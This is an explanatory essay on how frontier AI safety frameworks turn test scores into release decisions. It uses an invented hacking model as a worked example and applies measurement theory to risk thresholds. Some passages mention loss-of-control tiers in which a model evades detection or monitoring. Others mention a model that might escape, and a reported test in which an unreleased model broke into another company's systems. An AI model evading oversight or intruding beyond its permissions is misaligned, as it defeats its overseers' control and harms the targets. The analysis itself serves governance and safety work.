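# Incommensurable risk units in frontier AI safety frameworks

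## The decision and the quantities that enter it

A frontier safety framework is a published set of rules for how an AI developer will assess severe risks from its most capable models and what safeguards it will apply. These risks include a biological attack, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and a model escaping its developer's control. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frameworks in late 2023, when the research organisation METR also published a primer on the idea. The decisions that frameworks govern are whether to continue training a model, whether to let the company's own staff use it, whether to release it and to whom, what protections to add first, and when to stop.

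Each of these decisions is a yes or no, but to reach it, people at the company have to combine quantities that come in different units. Test results are scores, likelihood is a probability, and harm is measured in deaths or dollars. Safeguards cost money and turn away legitimate users. Some of these quantities may be incommensurable, meaning that they have no common unit.

### Who must have a framework

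The first industry-wide promise was the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed in May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, hosted by the British and South Korean governments. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and four more companies joined later. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has the full text under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to proceed with a model only if the remaining risk stayed below them. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. The commitments don't specify a unit for the thresholds, so a company may define them by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment contexts or other factors.

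California then made frameworks compulsory for the largest developers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, applies in full to a developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer must publish and comply with a framework that describes the thresholds it uses to spot capabilities that could pose a "catastrophic risk", which the statute defines by casualties and property damage. The framework must also cover the decision to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally".

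The EU AI Act places binding duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers can show compliance by voluntarily following the Code of Practice, published in July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Under the safety chapter (text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*), a signatory estimates the probability and severity of each harm, defines risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, and proceeds only if it finds the risk acceptable.

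In all three regimes, developers set their own limits. The Seoul commitments and California law require thresholds but don't set them, and the European code requires signatories to write and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk.

### One model, from test score to release

Kestrel is an invented AI model that is good at breaking into computer networks. All three regimes cover the company that makes it. Every figure below is also invented, but the calculation follows the structure that *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses for AI-assisted attacks.

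| Stage | Kestrel | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 24 of 32 steps of a simulated attack | steps completed |
| Capability level | "High" | place in a ranked list |
| Misuse | 3,000 attempts a year, of which 4% succeed | attempts per year; probability |
| Severity | $5 million per successful attack, and sometimes a death | dollars; deaths |
| Safeguards | $30 million a year, and some honest customers refused | dollars; lost benefits |
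| Decision | release to vetted customers only | yes or no |

The unit changes at every row, so somebody has to convert.

The test score comes from a cyber range, a mock corporate network that the model attacks under controlled conditions. Whether 24 steps out of 32 make Kestrel "High" depends on how the company reads a verbal description of that level. Few companies publish cut-off scores. Microsoft, for example, uses qualitative thresholds and defends them as more flexible. Even a perfect score would not establish that the model can succeed against real targets, because a cyber range is at best a proxy for them, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge.

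The next conversion is harder because a capability level describes the model, while the misuse row describes how many criminals would try, how often, and how successfully. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises developers for often failing to specify whether a threshold rates the model alone or the model used by a particular attacker. A model that can automate an attack for an expert may be of little help to a novice.

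The relevant quantity is Kestrel's uplift, the increase in what a person can do, or in their chance of success, that comes from using the model. Suppose criminals make 2,000 attempts a year without Kestrel, of which 2% succeed, and 3,000 with it, of which 4% succeed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) calls the rise in attempts "volume uplift" and the rise in the success rate "efficacy uplift". It also includes "target uplift", the ability to go after larger and better defended victims, which this example leaves out by holding the damage per attack fixed.

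Severity, meaning how bad the outcome is, can now come in. Multiplying attempts, probability of success and damage gives the expected harm in a year:

- without Kestrel, 2,000 × 0.02 × $5 million = $200 million
- with Kestrel, 3,000 × 0.04 × $5 million = $600 million

So Kestrel adds $400 million a year. If one in forty successful attacks shuts down a hospital system and kills one person, Kestrel also adds two expected deaths a year (three instead of one). To combine the deaths and dollars into one total, the company would need a dollar value for a death, which the calculation so far doesn't include.

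As a safeguard, the company could restrict Kestrel to vetted customers. Anterola and colleagues use a multiplier to represent how a model is released. The multiplier is 1 for a model that the public can use through an online interface and lower if access is restricted. It can rise above 1 if the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone can then copy the model and remove its protections. If vetting gives Kestrel a multiplier of 0.25, the added harm falls to $100 million and half a death a year. This is the residual risk, the risk left after safeguards are in place.

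Spending $30 million on safeguards to prevent $300 million of damage looks worthwhile, at least before counting the loss to security teams who would have used Kestrel for defence and can no longer get it. But that comparison settles only whether to buy the safeguards, not whether $100 million a year of harm, falling mostly on people who never chose to use Kestrel, is tolerable if it is released. Anterola and colleagues state that their calculation "does not determine release decisions". Under version 2 of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, the chief executive or someone the chief executive had designated made that decision, and also accepted any residual risk after hearing recommendations from an internal safety group.

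Few real decisions use every row of the table. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes the usual process as two thresholds in sequence. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The developer first checks whether the model has a capability that could enable extreme harm if the model were released without further safeguards. If it does, the developer adds safeguards and then judges whether the model is acceptable to deploy or train further. Murray and colleagues object that nobody measures risk itself in this process, so nobody can know how much the safeguards reduce it or justify the claim that they are sufficient.

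A company that takes the shorter route and skips the middle rows still makes the conversions, but it makes them all at once, when someone decides that the safeguards are good enough. There is a fair practical argument for this route. The Frontier Model Forum points out that when developers do put numbers on these risks, the numbers often rest on expert opinion, because AI has no historical record like the one nuclear engineers can draw on.

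### Where the threshold sits

A threshold marks a point on this chain. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes four types, which differ mainly in how far along the chain they are.

Compute thresholds apply first, before any testing. They are set as a number of calculations used in training, as in the Californian and European figures. Compute is easy to measure but only loosely tied to danger, because better algorithms can produce a risky model with less of it, and a very large model may have no dangerous abilities. The Frontier Model Forum considers compute at best a first filter for models that deserve a closer look, and the two laws use it in roughly that way.

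The second row of the table is the capability threshold, a described level of model ability that triggers safeguards or a halt. One example is the ability to give clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen. Developers can test for such an ability more easily than they can estimate a risk, but the threshold may not reflect how people will use the system after release.

A developer using an outcome threshold starts by listing the catastrophes it would not tolerate. It then writes scenarios in which someone uses a model to cause them, and tests whether its own model could "uniquely" enable one. The Forum gives Meta's framework as its example. Whether a model "uniquely" enables a scenario depends on the tools attackers already have, so an outcome threshold depends on the state of the world as well as on the model.

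A risk threshold is a limit stated directly as a probability and severity of harm. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts this figure with the practice of AI companies, which mostly use capabilities as a proxy for risk. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that risk thresholds are most directly linked to what society cares about, but thinks they are hard to apply for now, partly because there is too little data and partly because someone would have to decide how much harm is acceptable.

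METR has made the fullest count of what companies actually do. For METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), in its December 2025 version, staff compared twelve published policies:

| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |

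The three policies without capability thresholds are Cohere's, Naver's and NVIDIA's. METR does not count the policies that use compute, outcome or risk thresholds, so the evidence on those is less precise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. In February 2025, the Forum described outcome thresholds as still an emerging approach.

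METR's count of nine also includes companies that set their limits in different ways. Meta uses catastrophic outcomes, and xAI uses test scores. Google DeepMind, also among the nine, has a cyber threshold that Anterola and colleagues class as outcome-based because it refers to additional expected harm. They class OpenAI's as capability-based, and note that a single model could therefore cross OpenAI's "High" line without crossing Google DeepMind's. Some of the policies have changed since METR's count, including Anthropic's, which has replaced the version METR read.

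### Stated rules and unstated judgement

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that several experts who discussed thresholds around the AI Action Summit in Paris pointed to the difficulty of translating between thresholds at different levels of abstraction, such as risk and capability. Each translation is a change of unit. Which of these changes between a test score and a release follow a written rule, and which depend on an unstated judgement?

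Current frameworks contain both. One of xAI's criteria for deployment is a stated rule that a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted biology and chemistry questions on an internal benchmark. This rule goes directly from the first row of the table to the last, without estimating attackers, deaths or costs. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework required that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI released a "High" model. It gave no amount, so someone had to decide what counted as sufficient.

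An explicit conversion rule can still rely on shaky estimates. Murray and colleagues wrote down how they had nine cybersecurity experts translate benchmark scores into the number of attackers, the number of attempts, success rates and damage, and how they combined the answers into a yearly dollar figure. The experts' estimates varied far more on attackers, attempts and damage than on probabilities, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. Conversely, an experienced executive might make the right call on Kestrel by instinct and be unable to explain it.

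Better measurement only makes the risk estimates more accurate. Even if everyone knew for certain that Kestrel, behind its safeguards, would cause $100 million of damage a year and one death every two years, the company would still have to decide how to weigh deaths against dollars and how much of either is too much. The Seoul signatories agreed that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". An auditor with access to xAI's benchmark could check the 1-in-20 limit in an afternoon, but to check whether a risk is "sufficiently" small, the auditor would first have to find out what the person who approved the release meant by that word.

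## Scale types: what may be compared, added or multiplied

The figures for Kestrel include a count of steps, a level, a probability and several dollar amounts. A spreadsheet can add or multiply any of these, but whether the result means anything depends on how people assigned the numbers, which is the subject of measurement theory.

The usual classification of scales grew out of a dispute over whether anyone could measure a human sensation, such as the loudness of a tone. The British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider the question in 1932, but after seven years its members were deadlocked, mostly over what "measurement" meant. The psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose own loudness scale had been their test case, proposed a solution in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). He called any assignment of numerals by a consistent rule a measurement,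 and then sorted the rules into kinds. A scale's kind depends on how all its numbers could be changed without making it unfit for its purpose.

| Scale | Example | Changes that leave it just as good | What the numbers convey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | football shirt numbers | any relabelling that keeps different things apart | same or different |
| Ordinal | hardness of minerals | any relabelling that keeps the order | more or less |
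| Interval | temperature in °C or °F | multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | relative size of differences |
| Ratio | mass, length | multiplying by a positive constant | ratios, such as "twice as much" |
| Absolute | number of people in a room | none | the number itself |

Stevens listed only the first four types and treated counting as a ratio scale. In *Basic Measurement Theory*, Suppes and Zinnes (1963) give counting its own type because there is no unit to choose.

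Stevens also set out which statistics can be used with each type of scale. The median suits ordinal data, because the middle case stays in the middle under any relabelling that keeps the order. The mean requires at least an interval scale.

A property's scale type depends partly on how it is measured. Hardness is ordinal when geologists rank minerals by which scratches which, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* lists three other methods that put it on a ratio scale. New methods might likewise move a measure of AI capability from an ordinal scale to a ratio scale.

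### When a statement is meaningful

Suppes and Zinnes turned this idea into a definition. A statement containing numbers is meaningful exactly when every permitted change of scale leaves its truth or falsity unchanged. Roberts (2009) explains in *Measurement of Pollution* that this definition is meant to rule out claims that are artifacts of the chosen scale.

Suppose yesterday's high was 100°F and today's is 110°F, which is 1.10 times as high. In Celsius the same temperatures are 37.8 and 43.3, and the ratio is 1.15. Neither ratio is more correct, so "10% hotter" is meaningless unless the speaker names the scale, and even then it partly reflects how Fahrenheit is defined. Ratios of differences are the same on both scales. If today's rise is 0.95 times tomorrow's in Fahrenheit, it is also 0.95 times tomorrow's in Celsius.

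A meaningful statement can be false. Roberts gives the example of someone claiming to weigh a thousand times as much as the Statue of Liberty. The claim is meaningful because its truth value is the same in every unit, even though that value is false.

The definition applies to whole statements, so whether numbers may be added depends on how the sum will be used. Suppes and Zinnes show that it is meaningless to say that the high temperatures on two days add up to more than the high on a third. Yet it is meaningful to say that January's average high exceeded February's, even though calculating those averages requires adding temperatures.

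### Averaging and multiplying levels

Suppose a company rates its models on two risks, using levels 1 to 4 for each. Model A is at level 1 on the first risk and level 4 on the second. Model B is at level 3 on both. The company wants to know which model is riskier overall, and somebody proposes relabelling the top level as 10.

| Calculation | Model A | Model B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, top level labelled 4 | 2.5 | 3 | B |
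| Mean, top level labelled 10 | 5.5 | 3 | A |
| Product, top level labelled 4 | 4 | 9 | B |
| Product, top level labelled 10 | 10 | 9 | A |

The labels 1, 2, 3 and 10 are in the same order as 1, 2, 3 and 4, so on an ordinal scale they carry the same information. Changing the labels does not change either model. Rejecting the label 10 because level 4 is not that much worse than level 3 requires a claim about the size of the gap, and a company that can defend such a claim has more than an ordinal scale. Roberts makes the same point about a five-point scale of loudness, on which a similar relabelling reverses the order of two groups' averages.

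Engineers multiply ranks in failure mode and effects analysis, a standard method for finding weak points in a design. They rate severity from 1 to 10 and multiply it by other ratings to get a "risk priority number". Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, objects that multiplication is not defined on an ordinal scale. He observes that people who would never multiply "high risk" by "moderate impact" find it plausible to multiply 3 by 2, and that nobody can then explain what the 6 means.

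When an ordinal score is multiplied or divided by a number on a stronger scale, the ranking of the results can still depend on how the ordinal categories are labeled. Suppes (1959), in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*, imagines a psychologist who divides ordinal test scores by age. A seven-year-old who scores 3 gets 3/7, or 0.43, and a twelve-year-old who scores 7 gets 7/12, or 0.58. If the 3 is relabeled as 6, which is still below 7, the younger child ranks higher, with 0.86. Multiplying a severity category by a probability has the same defect. A category 2 harm with a 30% chance scores 0.6 and a category 4 harm with a 10% chance scores 0.4, but relabeling category 4 as 10 raises the second score to 1 and reverses the ranking.

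So the company can say only that A is lower on one risk and higher on the other. If one model were higher on both, it would stay higher under any relabelling that kept the levels in order. The company can't call A worse just because A's highest level is 4 and B's is 3. It would need a reason to rank level 4 on the second risk above level 3 on the first, which two separate ordinal scales don't provide.

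### Adding deaths to dollars

Deaths and dollars are measured on stronger scales than levels are, but adding them still fails the test. Suppose Model C would cause two expected deaths and $400 million of damage a year, and Model D three deaths and $100 million. Adding deaths to millions of dollars gives 402 for C and 103 for D, so C looks worse. With the damage in billions, the totals are 2.4 and 3.1, and D looks worse. Roberts gives the standard example, in which one person's average of weight and height exceeds another's in some units but not in others.

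Suppes and Zinnes begin by asking why science students learn never to add height to weight, but later learn to multiply velocity by time. Their definition explains the difference. Changing the unit of time multiplies every product by the same factor, so the products stay in the same order. Changing the unit of weight affects only one part of each sum, so the order of the sums can change.

Multiplying deaths by dollars therefore passes the test. With damage in millions of dollars, C scores 800 and D scores 300, and the ratio between them is the same in any currency. For ratings in independent units, Roberts considers it safer to compare geometric means, which are based on products, than ordinary averages. But the product of deaths and dollars, though meaningful, can still be a bad measure of harm, because a model that destroyed $100 billion of property and killed nobody would score zero.

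A sum can also pass the test if the company has a dollar value for a death, which Kestrel's total lacked. Changing the dollar unit then rescales both parts of the sum equally. The dollar value is an exchange rate, the amount of one harm that the company treats as equal to one unit of another, and measurement theory can't supply it.

Adding quantities in a shared unit may still measure the wrong thing. In the early 1970s, American analysts added up the mass of all the pollutants emitted into the air and concluded that carbon monoxide accounted for more than half. The claim was meaningful because every term was in the same unit of mass. But a gram of carbon monoxide does far less harm than a gram of nitrogen oxides. Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's health-based standards, which Roberts cites, 7,800 units of carbon monoxide were as tolerable as 330 units of nitrogen oxides. In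 an index that weighted each pollutant by its harmfulness, carbon monoxide made up just over 2% of the total.

Roberts accepts that both figures are meaningful in the technical sense but doubts that this settles much in practice. The weighted index gives the same score to five pollutants at 20% of their harmful levels as to one pollutant at 100%, even though only the single pollutant has reached a level with known ill effects.

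### Building a scale from trade-offs

Length is on a ratio scale because people can physically compare and combine the lengths of objects. Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, explains this with rigid rods. If two rods are placed side by side, the one that sticks out gets the larger number. If two rods laid end to end match a third, their numbers must add up to the third rod's number.

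A representation theorem proves that such numbers exist if the objects meet certain conditions. This justifies doing arithmetic on the numbers to draw conclusions about the rods. A companion uniqueness theorem shows how much choice remains in assigning the numbers, which for rods is only the unit.

We cannot add two AI capabilities by laying them end to end, as we can with the lengths of two rods. Psychologists had the same difficulty with sensations and attitudes. One solution was additive conjoint measurement, which R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey published in 1964. It starts from only a ranking of combinations of two factors. Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky treated it at length in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971).

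Luce (1965) stresses that the construction depends on trade-offs and needs no operation like joining rods. In one of his examples, a light object can have as much kinetic energy as a heavy one if it moves faster. With enough such matches, one can work out numerical scales for what mass and speed each contribute.

Imagine that Kestrel's safety team ranks combinations of capability level and breadth of release by how worrying they are. The aim is to find a number for each level and a number for each kind of release, such that adding them reproduces the team's ranking. The theorem guarantees that such numbers exist under these main conditions:

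- The team can compare any two combinations, and its comparisons never go round in a circle.
- The factors are independent. If level 3 worries the team more than level 2 when only staff have access, it also does so under every other kind of release, and the same goes for release at every level.
- The ranking satisfies double cancellation, a consistency condition on trade-offs.
- For any change in one factor, some change in the other exactly offsets it (solvability). A team ranking deaths and dollars would violate this if it held that no sum of money could offset a death.
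- Enough small equal steps will always exceed any large one (the Archimedean condition).

Double cancellation is easiest to see where it fails. In this invented ranking, 1 is the least worrying combination and 9 the most:

| | Staff only | Vetted customers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Level 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Level 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

A higher level is always ranked as worse, and so is a wider release, which means that the factors are independent. But the trade-offs between them conflict. Level 1 with vetted customers (3) ranks above level 2 with staff only (2), so widening access from staff to vetted customers outweighs a rise from level 1 to level 2. Level 2 with public release (8) ranks above level 3 with vetted customers (7), so widening access from vetted customers to the public outweighs a rise from level 2 to level 3. Widening access from staff to the public should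 then outweigh a rise from level 1 to level 3, but the team ranks level 1 with public release (4) below level 3 with staff only (5).

In symbols, let *f* be the number for a level and *g* the number for a kind of release. The first two comparisons require

- *f*(1) + *g*(vetted) > *f*(2) + *g*(staff)
- *f*(2) + *g*(public) > *f*(3) + *g*(vetted)

Adding the two lines and cancelling *f*(2) and *g*(vetted) from both sides gives *f*(1) + *g*(public) > *f*(3) + *g*(staff), which contradicts the table. So no set of numbers can reproduce this ranking as a sum. Multiplying positive numbers won't work either, because taking logarithms turns the products into sums.

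The team hasn't necessarily made a mistake, because it may believe that a level 3 model could escape and is therefore dangerous even inside the company. The effect of release would then depend on the level, and a single additive score would hide the danger the team is worried about.

If the conditions hold, both factors can be measured on interval scales with a shared unit. But Luce and Narens (1983) point out that the same ranking can be represented equally well by numbers that multiply instead of add, and that physicists conventionally use the multiplicative version. A ranking alone therefore can't establish whether two risk factors add or multiply.

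This result is encouraging for anyone who has to combine unlike quantities, because the comparisons themselves produce a common unit. But that unit measures the team's worry, not deaths or dollars, and a team with different trade-offs would get different scales. The method also needs finely graded factors. With only three levels and three kinds of release, widely different numbers can fit even a ranking that passes every consistency check.

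Test scores are a more promising application. The Rasch model, a statistical model of examinations, assumes that the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the person's ability and the question's difficulty, so people and questions are the two factors. *Fundamental Measurement* quotes Brogden's 1977 argument that data which fit this model must satisfy cancellation, and so put people and questions on an interval scale with a common unit. An AI benchmark could be put on an interval scale in the same way, with AI models in place of people, but someone would have to test whether its data fit the Rasch model.

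### The case against strict rules

Many statisticians reject Stevens's restrictions, and their best-known counterexample is a story that Frederic Lord published in 1953. *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (Velleman and Wilkinson, 1993) retells it. A professor who sells football shirt numbers at his university is accused of selling unusually low ones to first-year students. He protests that the numbers are only labels. The statistician he consults averages them anyway to test the accusation, arguing that the calculation doesn't depend on where the numbers came from. The test is reasonable because the students complained about the size of the numbers.

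Velleman and Wilkinson conclude that scale type depends on the question as well as the data. In their example, guests at a raffle received tickets numbered in order of arrival, and 126 won. One guest treated the number as a label when she checked her ticket, then as a count when she remarked that the room didn't seem to hold 126 people. One of the two statisticians, who had ticket 56, treated it as an order of arrival and realised he had come too early.

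Their main complaint is that the restrictions don't work. Researchers have often used "forbidden" statistics and got results that were scientifically sound and useful for decisions. Stevens had conceded a "pragmatic sanction" for averaging ordinal data on these grounds, and thought a ban would probably do no good. Tukey added that real instruments often distort their readings slightly, so the readings fall just short of an interval scale. Treating them only as ranks would discard much of their information. *Measured Inference*, a more recent article on the dispute, calls the two camps libertarians and bureaucrats and defends a position in between.

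Hand thinks the two sides often want different things from a number. In representational measurement, the numbers have to match relations among the objects, as with the rods. In operational measurement, the procedure defines the quantity, and the numbers are useful if they predict something. An average of ordinal scores can predict well. Relabelling the scores would give a different predictor, and one could test which predicts better.

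That defence is hard to use for capability levels. A formula earns the pragmatic sanction through a record of success, and there is almost no record of AI-enabled catastrophes to check a formula against. Velleman and Wilkinson also advise analysts who have reached a conclusion to check whether the scale it requires is reasonable for the data. To conclude from the averages that Model B is riskier than Model A, the company has to assume that the step from level 3 to level 4 is smaller than the step from level 1 to level 3, which may be true but needs a supporting argument.

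A company could instead adopt an average as a convention. An auditor could apply a rule such as "Stop if the mean level exceeds 3". Hand quotes a critic, Niederée, who thought this approach suited bureaucrats who want plausible formal rules, and replies that shared conventions are useful to other people too. Hand has a point, but under such a rule, whoever labels the top level 4 rather than 10 is setting policy and should have to defend the label as a policy choice.

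### Where the quantities in a framework fall

| Quantity | Scale type | Sound | Unsound without more evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability levels | ordinal | "level 3 is above level 2" | averaging levels; "twice as capable" |
| Benchmark scores | absolute as a count of tasks; at best ordinal as a measure of ability, unless a model such as Rasch's fits | "it completed 24 of 32 steps" | "75% shows three times the ability of 25%" |
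| Probabilities | absolute | "4% is twice 2%"; multiplying by deaths or dollars | multiplying by a severity category |
| Deaths | absolute as a count; ratio as a rate | adding; "three times as many" | adding to dollars with no exchange rate |
| Dollars | ratio | adding; "three times as much" | adding to deaths with no exchange rate |
| Severity categories | ordinal | ranking harms on the same scale | averaging; multiplying by a probability |

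Suppes calls probability an absolute scale, because certainty is always 1 and there is no unit to choose, while Krisper lists it as a ratio scale. Under either classification, it is meaningful to say that one event is twice as likely as another.

Benchmark percentages are also awkward because, as Velleman and Wilkinson point out, they have a limit at both ends and so fit none of Stevens's four types. Kestrel's 24 steps out of 32 are twice as many as 12, but if the last steps of the attack are much harder than the first, a model that completes 24 could be far more than twice as capable as one that completes 12, and the score alone would not show the difference.

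In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) choose an ordinal scale for the severity of AI harms because numerical scores are often arbitrary. Curators of the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported cases, have given the same incident different severity ratings. Vei and colleagues then summarise each type of harm in a single index, which on ordinal data is a linear transformation of an older index based on average ranks. But an average rank treats all steps between neighbouring categories as equal, and the order alone doesn't show that they are. Splitting one category in two would add a step and could change which type of harm ranks as most urgent.

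## Capability levels and whether they can be compared

Within one company's list for one risk, a higher capability level means a more dangerous model, other things being equal. Many decisions require comparing levels across risks or companies. A company short of safety staff has to decide whether its model's cyber level or its biology level is more urgent. A regulator wants to know whether "High" at OpenAI marks the same point as a similar description at Anthropic.

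### The current wording

The oldest thresholds still in use at the three leading companies come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI applied the framework's second version when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but it was already rewriting the framework. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) traces the rewrite to OpenAI's conclusion that Astra might have reached the top cyber threshold and to a test in which another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, in late September the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices.

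Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) moved from version 3.0 to 3.1 on 17 April 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July. The table summarizes the three companies' thresholds for cyber, biological and AI research risks. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and a zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.

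| Risk | Company and level | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | OpenAI, High | Removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" |
| Cyber | OpenAI, Critical | Finds and exploits zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human help, or carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from only a general goal |
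| Cyber | Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Cyber | Anthropic | (no threshold) |
| Biology | OpenAI, High | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats |
| Biology | OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or completes the engineering or synthesis of a regulated or novel biological threat with no human help |
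| Biology | Google DeepMind, CBRN tracked level | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks with "significant but not severe harm" |
| Biology | Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Helps the same people enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Biology | Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to get and deploy weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
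| Biology | Anthropic, novel weapons | Replaces the rare specialist whom a well-resourced team would need to design and deploy new weapons as harmful as COVID-19 or worse |
| AI research | OpenAI, High | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant |
| AI research | OpenAI, Critical | Is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, for several months |
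| AI research | Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 | Has led to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| AI research | Google DeepMind, automation level 1 | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost |
| AI research | Anthropic, automated R&D | Could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or has probably helped to double the rate of AI progress |

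Google DeepMind's tracked levels are new in version 3.1. They sit below its older "critical" levels, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against both. Anthropic's lack of a cyber category is also fairly recent. Version 2.2 of its policy described a cyber capability but left the threshold undecided, and version 3.0 dropped the category, as Anterola and colleagues found when they compared the three companies' texts.

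A threshold's wording can change while its name stays the same. Until May 2026, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covered models that could "significantly help" teams with moderate resources and expert backing. In its April safety report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic conceded that "many models already" did this if the words were read literally, but thought that reading missed the risks it cared about. Anthropic revised the threshold in version 3.3, and the current text requires the model to stand in for a scarce specialist. The same model could therefore have met the threshold as written in April but not as written in July. Anyone who reports that a model has or hasn't crossed this threshold needs to give the version number.

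### The same tier in two domains

In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers for each of three risks:

| Tier | Cyber offence | CBRN | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No more help than public sources, or material help with operations that use known methods | Minimal advantage over public information, or minor help to experts | Reliable on complex tasks but below expert level; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios |
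| 2 | Substantial help to small organisations, in the same terms as "High" | Helps novices create known threats, as in "High" | Roughly equal to an expert on long, complex tasks, and reliably evades detection |
| 3 | As in "Critical" | As in "Critical" | Better than the best experts on most complex projects; monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading control |

The document also covers harmful manipulation but sets no tiers for it, because OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may suit that risk better than testing before release. OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

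Suppose that Kestrel, the invented hacking model, reaches Tier 2 in both biology and cyber, and the company has time to strengthen only one set of safeguards before launch. The shared number doesn't help the company choose, because the tiers describe different kinds of change. In cyber, Tier 2 mostly means that attackers can automate and scale what they already do. In CBRN, it means that novices gain an ability that once took training. In loss of control, a model reaches Tier 2 only if it has both expert skill and the ability to hide what it is doing.

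Three cyber tiers and three CBRN tiers can be combined into a single ranking in 20 ways, not counting ties, if each list keeps its own order. Common sense rules out a few, such as the one that places cyber Tier 1 above CBRN Tier 3. But the tables don't specify where cyber Tier 2 belongs among the CBRN tiers.

OpenAI's descriptions of the harms also differ in kind between domains. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI expects that a model at Critical in biology could lead to "millions of deaths". For Critical in cyber, it describes a catastrophe through military or industrial systems but gives no number. High in AI research has no direct victims, and OpenAI treats it as a milestone showing that AI may be starting to speed up its own development.

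Even a single tier in a single domain can cover unequal harms. A model is Tier 2 in CBRN if it helps novices create known biological or chemical threats, yet OpenAI tests biological abilities first because it considers biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones.

One could defend the shared labels as descriptions of the response rather than the danger. In every domain, OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model at High, and also during development for a model at Critical, and an auditor could check this. The defence works better for Critical than for High, where the required safeguards vary by domain. A model at High in biology needs strong security and protection against misuse. A model at High in cyber also needs protection against its own misbehaviour if OpenAI uses it widely in-house. For a model at High in AI research, the table of requirements lists only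 security.

At Google DeepMind, the mismatch between labels and responses is plainer. All its critical levels have the number 1, but the recommended protection against theft of the model differs:

| Google DeepMind level | Recommended security level |
|---|---|
| CBRN uplift level 1 | 2+ |
| Cyber uplift level 1 | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation level 1 | 2+ |
| AI research acceleration level 1 | 3 |
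| AI research automation level 1 | 4 |

So "level 1" only means the first level on each scale. Google DeepMind also reaches the three entries of 2+ by different arguments, so they don't show that the dangers are equal. Defences against some CBRN threats are hard to build, which favours more security, but the people the model would help most are unlikely to be skilled enough to steal it. Well-resourced states might well want to steal a cyber model, but Google DeepMind stops at 2+ because defenders could adapt and tighter security would slow innovation.

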